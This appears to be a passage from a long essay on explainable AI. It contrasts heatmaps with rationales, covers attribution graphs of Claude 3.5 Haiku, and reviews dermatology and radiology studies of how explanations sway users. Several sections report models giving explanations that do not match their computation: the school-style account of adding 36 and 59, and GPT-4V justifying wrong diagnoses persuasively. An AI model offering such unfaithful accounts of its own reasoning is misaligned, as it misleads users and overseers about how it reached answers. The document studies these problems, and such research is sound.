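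The caption experiment suggests that even the simpler question can be too hard if the heatmap marks several things. A legend could explain what the colours mean, but a viewer would still have to add up hundreds of small values by eye. Chu and colleagues gave their participants a short guide to the heatmaps and think that extensive training might have changed their results. They also note that in earlier work on a different task, training people to read heatmaps did not improve their performance when they could also see the model's predictions.

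The experiments with wolves and leaves are the best evidence for the fourth premise, that people can use what they learned on new cases. In both, people predicted the network's answers without a heatmap in front of them, and did so more accurately than a comparable group. Once they knew which part of the image the network relied on, they could see for themselves whether it showed snow or the veins of a leaf. With the foxes, people knew which part the network relied on but still could not predict its answer.

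An auditor who suspects a spurious cue is often like the people who studied the wolves, because a tag or a patch of snow is easy to recognise once it is pointed out. The radiologist is usually more like the people who studied the foxes. If a benign and a malignant growth appear in the same part of the lung, a heatmap can correctly mark both without helping her predict when the model will confuse them.

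## The difference between showing a model and showing a rationale

The fox heatmaps showed people something true about the network without giving them its reason for answering "kit fox".

A picture of a model shows its parts, its representations or the flow of information between them. A rationale states what the model took as evidence and how that evidence supports the conclusion. "The ears are very large for the head, and kit foxes have larger ears than red foxes" is a rationale for the label "kit fox". A heatmap of the ears would leave out their size and the comparison with red foxes.

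A rationale often depends on a contrast. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, cite the philosopher van Fraassen, who held that an explanation always answers why one possibility occurred rather than others. The animal in the photograph has four legs, but that is no reason to call it a kit fox rather than a red fox.

Whether something shows a model or a rationale depends on its content, so a picture can in principle express a rationale. For example, a diagram of labelled boxes and arrows can set out an argument. Text may also contain no rationale, as with a written list of AlexNet's 60 million weights.

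Goebel, Chander and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable AI*, argue that people often gain no insight into a model even when they understand its mathematics. They call for explicit modelling and reasoning tools that explain how and why a system reached a result. One of their examples is a captioning system that described a dog lying half under a bed as "A dog sitting on a hardwood floor". A heatmap could mark the dog, but a developer would still not know why the system produced the word "sitting".

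They also describe an example of the kind of system they want, in which a network called Deep Tensor learns which biological interactions lead to disease. The system takes the factors that most influenced a classification and looks them up in a graph of published medical knowledge. The user then sees a path of interactions, with links to medical texts that support each step. Unlike a heatmap, this path connects the evidence to the conclusion. But the steps come from the medical literature, so they are evidence that the conclusion is reasonable, not that the network reached it this way.

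Rosenfeld and Richardson compare six ways of explaining a model for faithfulness and explicitness. Explicitness is how readily the intended user understands the explanation. Small decision trees and other transparent models rank highest on both, and visualisation ranks lowest on explicitness. They write that typical heatmaps highlight important parts of the input without explaining the model's logic, and that ordinary users often find them hard to understand.

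The two researchers based this ranking on their judgement of the literature rather than measurement, and they offer it only as a guideline. Their exceptions include partial dependence plots, which they consider much more faithful and explicit than many other visualisations. Such a plot is a curve of the model's average output against one feature, such as a patient's age. It shows whether a higher age counts for or against a diagnosis on average, which is part of what a rationale would contain.

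### Two classifiers with the same heatmap

Suppose two classifiers label the same photograph "cat", and a coarse heatmap for each marks the cat's body. One classifier responds to the animal's outline and the other to the texture of its fur. The first classifier's score is s, the strength of a cat-like outline, and the second's is t, the strength of cat-like fur. In this photograph, both scores are 1.

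Covering the body lowers both scores to 0, so both heatmaps correctly give that region a contribution of 1. The heatmaps are faithful and identical, but the classifiers respond differently to other images. Only the shape classifier would call a black silhouette of a cat (s = 1, t = 0) a cat, and only the texture classifier would mistake a piece of cat-like fake fur (s = 0, t = 1) for one.

Someone who has seen only the heatmaps cannot tell which classifier will make which mistake. A more detailed heatmap might give her a hint by marking the edge of the body more strongly than the middle, but she would have to test that hint on altered photographs.

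### A small network drawn in full

Drawing more of the model does not necessarily solve the problem. Consider a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, two inner units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

A drawing with five circles and six lines can show this entire network, including every weight and constant. Anyone can work through the four possible pairs of inputs and find that the output is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network easily passes Lipton's strict test of transparency.

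Suppose a shop uses the network to flag suspicious orders. The input x₁ is 1 if the customer's card is foreign, and x₂ is 1 if the parcel is going abroad. The shop flags an order when the card and the delivery address don't match, because the card may be stolen. The drawing contains the weights 1 and −2, but nothing about theft. The same drawing could represent a staircase light with two switches, where the output isn't a conclusion from evidence.

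A person who can use the drawing to calculate every output understands what this network will do, and she needs no rationale for that. But a customer who complains about a blocked order wants to know why a mismatch counts against him, which the drawing doesn't show.

### A correct reason that the model did not use

A written explanation can have the opposite fault. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

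This is a sound argument for 95, but when the researchers traced the computation, they found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested this account by interfering with the model. When the part that represented the final 6 was suppressed, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support the claim that there are two separate processes, but they don't confirm every detail of the account.

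Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way. The written explanation can still help a pupil check that 95 is right, but it would mislead someone who wanted to predict the model's mistakes. If the model's rough estimate were 101 instead of 92, its answer would be 105, an error that forgetting to carry would not produce.

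### Introspection and justification

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspective explanations from justifications. An introspective explanation describes how a model determined its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how visible evidence fits the output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose to generate justifications because people who do not know how such models work may find them more useful.

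Their system writes sentences about photographs of 200 bird species. A classifier turns the photograph into a list of 8,192 numbers and predicts the species, and a text generator uses both to write a sentence word by word. During training, the generator is rewarded for matching sentences that people wrote about the same photograph. It also earns a reward of

R(w) = p(C | w)

where w is the sentence, C is the correct species, and p(C | w) is the probability that a separate program assigns to C after reading only the sentence. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, so it earns little. Mentioning the grebe's red eye earns more. The separate program is a weak judge, since it named the right species for only 22% of new sentences by people, but guessing would give 0.5%.

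Neither reward depends on how the classifier reached its answer. The predicted species also influences what the generator writes about the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that knowing the species could correct a generator that mistakes a red eye for a red eyebrow. It could also make the generator mention a red eye because grebes usually have one, even if the classifier relied on the neck. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) describes a variant in which the generator receives a chosen target label instead of the predicted one, so it can justify a decision the classifier never made.

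Park, Hendricks and colleagues tried to provide both kinds of explanation in *Attentive Explanations* (2016). Their pointing-and-justifying model answers questions about photographs and writes a sentence to support each answer. It produces two heatmaps by assigning attention weights to a 14 by 14 grid of cells in the photograph, once to choose the answer and again to write the sentence.

Park and colleagues conclude that a model need not use the same evidence to make a decision and to justify it. For a photograph of a skier, the heatmap for the model's answer concentrated on the skis and legs, while the heatmap for the sentence justifying that answer marked other evidence that the sentence mentioned. Showing both heatmaps can reveal a difference that someone reading only the sentence would miss.

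Researchers disagree about how to classify heatmaps. Park and colleagues count their attention maps as introspective because the model uses the attention weights in its computation. Rosenfeld and Richardson think that many visualisations mainly justify a particular outcome, since they do not explain the model's logic. Both views are partly right, because a faithful heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not how that evidence supported the answer. Viewers have to work that out for themselves, and they may supply a reason that the model did not use.

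### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can be faithful to how a model works without being plausible, meaning convincing to people, and the reverse is also true. The school method is a plausible explanation of how a model adds 36 and 59, but apparently not a faithful one. "Filter 2 has a high activation" may be faithful, but it will not persuade a birdwatcher.

A later version of the pointing-and-justifying model shows how much the two can differ. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) asked people to mark the evidence for an answer in each photograph. They then compared the model's heatmaps with these marks using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the cells in the same order and about 0 if the maps are unrelated.

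| Heatmap | Questions about photographs | Recognising activities |
|---|---|---|
| Attention used to choose the answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Attention used to explain the answer | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Heatmaps from the part of the system that explained the answer matched what people marked more closely than heatmaps from the part that chose it. For activities, the attention used to choose the answer had almost no relation to what people marked. Anyone who saw only the explanation heatmaps would think the system based its answer on much the same evidence as a person would.

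Park and colleagues also asked judges to compare the model's sentences with human-written justifications for 1,000 correct answers in each task, without telling them which were which. At least two of three judges rated the model's sentence as good as or better than the human one for 45.1% of the questions and 38.2% of the activities. This measures plausibility, because the judges had no information about the model's computation.

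In another test, people guessed whether the system had answered correctly. They saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not its answer. Half of its answers were right. For questions, people guessed correctly 70.0% of the time with the full explanation and 57.5% without any explanation. For activities, the figures were 80.5% and 51.5%.

These results do not show that people learned how the system decides. Its explanations justify whatever answer it gave. If the correct activity is mowing a lawn and the sentence mentions a vacuum cleaner, a person can tell that the system got it wrong without knowing why. The test also cannot show what the heatmap contributed, because no group saw it without a sentence.

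Highlighting can come closer to a rationale when the input is text. Rosenfeld and Richardson write that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola used the word "rationale" for a justification of a single decision, and produced one by highlighting the passages responsible for a classification. Suppose a program classifies a hotel review as negative and highlights "the heating never worked". The reader can easily see what the evidence is and why it counts against the hotel. The meaning of a highlighted patch of a photograph is rarely as obvious.

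A developer can guarantee that such a passage is faithful in one respect by dividing the program into two parts. One part selects a passage, and the other classifies the review from that passage alone, so words outside the passage cannot directly affect the classification. But the selector reads the whole review, so it could learn to pick a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The classifier could then label the reviews perfectly from the punctuation. The highlighted passage would contain everything the classifier used, but it would not give the reader a reason for the classification.

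### A drawing of the computation behind one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one particular word. These graphs are the hardest case for the distinction between a picture of a model and a rationale, because some of them read like arguments. Researchers at Anthropic used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They also studied how the model added 36 and 59.

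A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some layers use attention to move information between tokens, and others process the information at each token. Many units in the processing layers have several meanings, so the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what those layers do with a much larger set of features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at any one token.

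Replacing the model's own units with these features gives a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a small 18-layer model, and it predicted the same next token as the original for only about half of the test prompts. To study a given prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections for the difference and keep the original model's attention fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

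Each active feature becomes a node in the graph, and so does each correction. The strength of the arrow from a feature s to a feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection for this prompt. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the arrow has a strength of 2. If another feature contributes −0.6, the total is 1.4, and t becomes active if the total of all its incoming arrows exceeds its threshold.

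Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour explained falls by 20%. The result may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then read examples of text that activate each feature, name the feature and combine related features into groups called supernodes.

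In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasoned in two steps, alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A heatmap of the prompt could have marked "Dallas" and "capital", but it could not have shown the step through "Texas", because that word does not appear in the prompt.

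### How researchers check and label the graphs

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test the graph on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state features affect the answer as the graph suggests.

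Some agreement between a graph and an experiment is uninformative, because the researchers hold parts of the model fixed while they change a feature, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. They also found that differences between the original model and the one used to build the graph grew considerably from layer to layer.

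The original graphs also didn't show why the model's attention moved information from one token to another, only what information it moved. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "small", one crucial interaction worked by changing attention, so the graph missed it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

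In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They published the successes, and said that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Grouping and naming the features by hand takes a long time. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to work out the final diagram. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this labour, and *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups the nodes and writes descriptions of the groups.

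Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and let it group them. These groups scored as high on automated measures of interpretability as groups made by people. On 100 two-step prompts about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step 97 times. Because the researchers chose a task whose intermediate step they knew in advance, this result does not show that attribution graphs explain 97% of prompts in general. The estimate of a quarter covered whatever prompts Anthropic's team had tried. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia passages and had a language model pick out those worth a person's attention.

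Automatic labels could bring back the problem of plausibility. A language model trained on text about Dallas and Texas may give a group of features the label that makes the best story, even if it is wrong. The experiment with California features tests such a label better than asking whether it sounds right.

### Whether a labelled graph is a rationale

Without its labels, the Dallas graph would show as little about reasons as the drawing of the fraud network. A viewer would see that one numbered node activates another, but not what either stands for. With labels, she can read the graph as an argument: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the answer is Austin.

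The arrows in the graph represent causes. An arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" means that the "Texas" features increased the activation of the "say Austin" features. The reader interprets this as a reason because she knows that Austin is the capital of Texas. If a model had wrongly learned that Houston was the capital, an arrow from "Texas" to "say Houston" would look the same. That graph would still show the model's rationale, although a bad one, and seeing it would help a developer who wanted to correct the model.

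A labelled graph that has held up in such experiments can therefore show a rationale, at least for simple prompts like this one. But it is doubtful whether it counts as a visualisation alone, because much of the rationale is in the labels. A legend explains what the colours or arrows in a picture mean, whereas each label in an attribution graph is somebody's interpretation of a part of the model, chosen for its role in this particular answer.

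The graphs can also help people test written rationales. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and builds a small graph for each sentence. It does this to find reasoning that, like the description of carrying the 1, does not match the computation.

### Rationalisation or simplification

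Some critics consider every explanation made after the decision a rationalisation, a story fitted to a known answer. The sentences about birds are an obvious target, because the generator receives the answer before it writes the reason. Attribution graphs are open to the same charge, because they come from a different network from the model being explained, and people group and name the features after seeing the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

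Defenders of such explanations reply that useful explanations nearly always simplify, as the ideal gas law does. Rosenfeld and Richardson discuss one philosophical theory in which an explanation gives people the knowledge they ask for, so it can leave out what they do not need.

This reply is convincing for some explanations but not all. The gas law leaves things out, but it depends on how gases behave, and if they behaved very differently, experiments would have shown it to be wrong. A rationalisation doesn't depend on what it describes in this way. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59 in some third way, it would probably have given the same account of carrying the 1. The useful test of any explanation is therefore whether it would have been different if the model had reached the same answer in another way.

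By this standard, an attribution graph is a simplification if it has been tested and only a hypothesis if it hasn't, however convincing its labels are. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so the results could have contradicted their graph. One result partly did, when the model answered 91 instead of the expected 92 in an experiment on 36 + 59. The correction nodes also show where the replacement model fails to account for the original.

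A rationalisation can still be useful to someone who can check it. The addition method taught in school proves that 36 + 59 is 95, however the model got the answer. Park and colleagues observe that people's explanations of their own decisions do not necessarily match their original reasoning either, yet explaining decisions is an important part of how people learn from each other. A radiologist who reads that there is fluid at the base of the lung can look for it on the X-ray and judge the diagnosis. But if the sentence is unconnected to the model's computation, it doesn't help her predict what the model will get wrong on the next X-ray.

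### Whether a picture contains the reason

The third premise, that the picture contains the information needed to answer the viewer's question, holds for many questions about places, parts and similarity. For example, an auditor who asks whether a classifier relies on a copyright tag does not need a full rationale. If a faithful heatmap marks the tag and little else, she can see that the classifier is relying on worthless evidence, even if she doesn't know how it uses the tag.

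Visualisation alone is usually not enough to understand why the evidence supports a model's answer. For example, a radiologist may want to know why the model took a shadow for a tumour rather than a scar. A heatmap that marks the shadow would not explain this, nor would an embedding map of similar scans or a picture of what one unit responds to, even if these pictures were more faithful to the model. An attribution graph might explain it if researchers could trace the decision and name the features correctly, but the radiologist would then depend on their words as well as the drawing.

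## What words, examples and interaction add to a picture

If a picture rarely contains the reason for a decision, an obvious remedy is to add something to it, such as a written explanation, photographs of similar cases, or controls that let people change the input and watch the output. These additions might supply the missing information, or they might just make the model's answer more convincing. Either effect would raise people's accuracy as long as the model is usually right, so researchers have to look at cases where the model is wrong to tell the two effects apart.

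Skin cancer is a good field for such comparisons because its developers already use several kinds of explanation. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on skin cancer diagnostic tools that offered explanations. Seventeen used images, most often Grad-CAM heatmaps, and eight used text based on concepts dermatologists know.

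### Four kinds of help with the same diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a heatmap with other kinds of help in two large experiments. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The researchers chose the photographs so that, for every participant, the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Their task was much harder because they could enter any disease. The AI diagnosed roughly 80% of these photographs correctly.

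Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The rest saw the diagnosis explained by a Grad-CAM heatmap, three photographs of similar cases, or a short text. About half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing any of this, and the others saw it straight away.

A separate AI wrote the text. The researchers sent the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis in a few bullet points. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's computation, so every text was a justification in Hendricks and colleagues' sense rather than an introspective explanation. When the classifier mistook a mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote reasons for calling it a melanoma.

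### How lay people used the help

Lay people judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly before they saw the AI's help and 75.8% with it. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles that they would otherwise have called melanomas. They could have scored 83.3% by copying the AI every time.

The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points. The physicians' column counts only the diagnosis they entered first.

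| Help | Lay people, all photographs | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| With Grad-CAM heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| With similar cases | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| With text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Text seems to have helped lay people most, but the differences between the four overall gains were not statistically significant. The heatmap added only 0.7 points to the gain from the diagnosis alone.

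Lay people had only two answers to choose from, so when their accuracy fell on photographs the AI got wrong, more of them had agreed with it. With text, agreement rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The larger rise for wrong answers may only mean that people already agreed with most of the right ones. But none of the four explanations raised agreement with right answers while lowering it with wrong ones, as they would have if they had helped people tell good advice from bad.

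Adding the gain on right answers to the loss on wrong ones gives a rough measure of how strongly people followed the AI. The total is 23.2 points for the bare diagnosis, 24.8 with a heatmap, 27.9 with similar cases and 34.5 with text. Lay people followed the AI 11.3 points more with text than with the bare diagnosis, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). The other two explanations did not differ significantly from the bare diagnosis.

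Whether this helps depends on how accurate the AI is. If p is the share of photographs it gets right, g the gain on those and l the loss on the others, the overall change is

change = p × g − (1 − p) × l

With text and an AI that is right ten times out of 12, this gives the gain of 7.7 points in the table. If the AI were right only 60% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the result would be 0.6 × 13.4 − 0.4 × 21.1, or −0.4 points. Lay people would do slightly worse with the AI and its fluent explanations than on their own. They might become more suspicious of an AI that made so many mistakes, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that.

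### Why the text was convincing

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, text helped lay people about as much as heatmaps or similar cases if the explanations were good, but about 11 points more than heatmaps and about nine points more than similar cases if they were poor. Text had an advantage only when the explanations were poor, which suggests that lay people were responding to its form more than its content. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT, that lay people even found explanations more convincing when these were vague or generic.

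Xu and colleagues suggest that text is easy to accept because it connects a visible feature to a conclusion, whereas people have to work out for themselves what a heatmap means. This connection therefore makes text more persuasive as well as closer to a rationale.

GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it more often described ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. For a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. Participants had learned before the test that asymmetry is a warning sign. A lay person who checked the photograph could have seen the asymmetry and taken it as confirmation of the label. She needed to know how often harmless moles look like this, but neither the photograph nor the text contained that information.

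This effect also occurs in doctors. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) asked three experienced doctors to judge whether patients' complaints fitted given diagnoses. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often after reading a language model's explanations, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. The sample was very small, and the extra agreement was not necessarily mistaken, because most of the diagnoses may have been right. But agreement alone doesn't show that the doctors learned anything from the explanations.

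### Physicians and medical students

In the dermatology experiments, the four kinds of help ranked in the opposite order for physicians and lay people. Physicians gained most from the bare diagnosis (25.8 points) and least from text (17.7 points). But DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article on the published version, notes that this gap was not statistically significant. The ranking also changes if a case counts as correct when any of the physician's three diagnoses is right. The preprint then gives a gain of 48.8 points with heatmaps, 45.0 with the bare diagnosis and 36.9 with text. The safest conclusion is that no explanation clearly improved on the bare diagnosis.

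Wrong answers from the AI had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that expertise protects people from being misled. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. They also failed to use much of the AI's good advice. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, whereas copying the AI would have made it right about four times out of five. Some of their apparent skill at rejecting errors may have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

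A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because the students did the same task. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians. The preprint counts a participant as deferential if she was correct only on cases the AI also got right. This measure doesn't separate trust in the AI from medical knowledge. A student who ignores the AI and gives her own wrong diagnosis counts as deferential, while a physician who knows the disease does not. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before seeing the AI's advice.

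Text did help the physicians in one respect, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. The physicians apparently compared the written reasons with what they already knew and became more cautious when the two did not match. Lay people had much less knowledge to compare the reasons with, and text made their confidence a worse guide when the AI was wrong.

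The timing of the text also mattered. The share of physicians who were fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's diagnosis and the text before forming their own opinion than among those who answered first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, but Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that they can test the AI's against their own.

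The experiments have other limits. Participants judged photographs without a medical history or an examination, which is not how doctors normally diagnose skin disease. GPT-4V was instructed to list only the criteria it was certain of, which may have made its text sound more confident than it should have. No participant saw a heatmap and a text together, so the experiments compare the two but do not show what words add to a picture.

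### Similar cases

Showing similar cases is closely related to drawing an embedding map, because both rely on the idea that similar inputs have similar representations. Xu and colleagues compared the representation of the new photograph with those of the training photographs, using the cosine distance:

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x and y are the two lists of activations. The product x · y is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, meaning its straight-line distance from a list of zeros. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the distance is 0, because the formula compares only the relative sizes of the activations within each list.

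This method uses the full representations, so it avoids the distortions that t-SNE introduces when it reduces them to two dimensions. It also shows people photographs instead of dots. A physician may recognise a feature that the cases share even if nobody has a word for it.

But the retrieved photographs all had the same label as the AI's prediction, which makes the evidence one-sided. Suppose 12 of the 20 training photographs most similar to a new one show moles and eight show melanomas. If the AI answers "mole", the participant sees three moles. She has no way of knowing about the eight melanomas, which are the best reason to doubt the answer. Three photographs chosen without regard to their labels would sometimes have included a melanoma.

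Xu and colleagues suggest that similar cases are safer for the public than text, because they encourage people to compare instead of just accepting an answer. Their own results support this only modestly. When the AI was wrong, similar cases lowered lay people's accuracy by 17.0 points, less than text did but more than the heatmap or the bare diagnosis. The meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues were more encouraging, since people caught more of the AI's errors with photographs of similar plates than with lists of ingredients. A plate of food is much more familiar than a melanoma, so those participants could judge for themselves whether the examples were alike.

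### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Written explanations did much better in a radiology trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from a language model: a single diagnosis, a differential diagnosis comparing several possible diseases, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The 101 radiologists judged real cases with images such as CT and MRI scans, according to LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen*.

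Radiologists who saw an AI diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The improvement was 9.7 points over radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis and 7.2 points over those who saw a diagnosis alone (p = 0.040), so about five of the 12.2 points probably came from the diagnosis itself.

The trial tested text without heatmaps. It shows that words can add something to a bare diagnosis for experts who have the scan in front of them, but it doesn't show whether words would add as much to a picture of what the model used. The radiologists could also check the written steps against the scan, whether or not the model had followed those steps.

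The results may differ from those of the dermatology experiments because the text explanations had different content. LMU München describes step-by-step explanations that covered features of the image, clinical clues and reasons for ruling out other diseases, while GPT-4V's bullet points only supported a fixed diagnosis. Reasons for ruling out other diseases explain why one diagnosis fits better than another, which a heatmap doesn't do. They also give an expert more claims to check.

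Naming alternatives alone did not produce this benefit. The differential diagnosis led to the smallest improvement of the three, about 2.5 points over working without AI, and radiologists were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that a list of several diseases seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

The readers also differed in expertise. Radiologists interpret such scans every day, while the primary care physicians were working near the limits of their competence. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a South Korean study in which ten readers judged 100 chest cases with a language model's help. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect people from persuasive but incorrect reasons. No experiment has varied the text and the reader's expertise separately enough to show which matters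 more.

The radiology trial is nevertheless the best evidence that words can inform as well as persuade. LMU München reports that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists adopt the AI's correct suggestions and recognise wrong ones. Lay people who read GPT-4V's texts agreed more with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

### Words and a heatmap together

Kayser and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested heatmaps combined with text, which the dermatology experiments had not done. They asked 85 healthcare practitioners to analyse chest X-rays with an AI's advice, explained by heatmaps, text or both. Text alone led to significant over-reliance on the AI, and adding a heatmap reduced it.

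Here the picture improved the words. A likely reason is that the two can contradict each other. If the text mentions fluid at the base of the left lung and the heatmap marks the right shoulder, the practitioner can see that something is wrong, though not which of them to believe. This check fails if a program writes its text from the heatmap, because the two will then agree even when both are wrong.

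Kayser and colleagues also found that the usefulness of each kind of explanation depended on how much correct information it contained and whether its quality matched that of the advice. An explanation full of accurate observations is most useful when the advice is right, but can do harm when the advice is wrong, as in the example of the irregular mole.

Another team built a system for diagnosing melanoma that marks regions of the skin and describes them in dermatologists' own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave these explanations. Neither result shows better understanding, since persuasive text can raise both confidence and trust. A later study with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*,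 measured their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and recognising harmless moles. It was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well.

That is a small but statistically significant benefit for people who already know the subject. While 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. The comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the marked regions, the descriptions or the two together.

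### Professionals who misread their own tools

Training in data science should help people read the pictures correctly, but it may not replace added explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more to examine how they use two common visual tools. One draws a curve for each feature of a model that is interpretable by design. The other displays Shapley values, which Chromik and colleagues used for their loan table.

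Many of them trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. A lack of general technical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since their jobs included building and checking models. But knowing how to train a model does not teach someone what a particular chart measures. A wrong reading may also go unnoticed, because a developer has no reason to look up how the program calculated a chart if it seems to confirm what she expected.

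Short instructions do not solve the problem either. Lay people in the dermatology experiments still followed the AI's wrong answers after a lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, practice questions with feedback, and an introduction to the AI and its explanations. This preparation taught them what to look for, but they saw the 12 photographs without feedback, so they had no chance to learn when the AI fails.

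### Watching and doing

Long before explainable AI existed, computer science teachers used animations to teach algorithms. A sorting animation, for example, shows a row of bars swapping places until they are in order of height. It is faithful because it shows the steps the algorithm takes, and it contains everything a student needs to work out the rule. If watching a good picture were enough for understanding, students should be able to understand the algorithm by watching the animation.

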